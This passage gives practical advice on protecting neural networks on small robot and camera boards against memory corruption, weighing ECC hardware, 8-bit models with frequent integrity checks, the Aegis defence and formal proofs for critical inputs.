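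The owner of a small device often can't change its memory, and Wang and colleagues note that some boards made for running AI in robots and cameras have no ECC. A maker still choosing hardware should prefer a board that has it. Otherwise, the best-supported choice is an 8-bit network with frequent integrity checks and an intact copy to reload. The checks are quick, since reading a 6-megabyte model at two gigabytes a second takes about three milliseconds. Aegis is a sensible addition for an image classifier, particularly as it also saves time, but the results of attacks on it are too mixed for an owner to rely on it alone. If the network is small and a wrong answer could cause a crash, a proof for the most important inputs is worth the effort.
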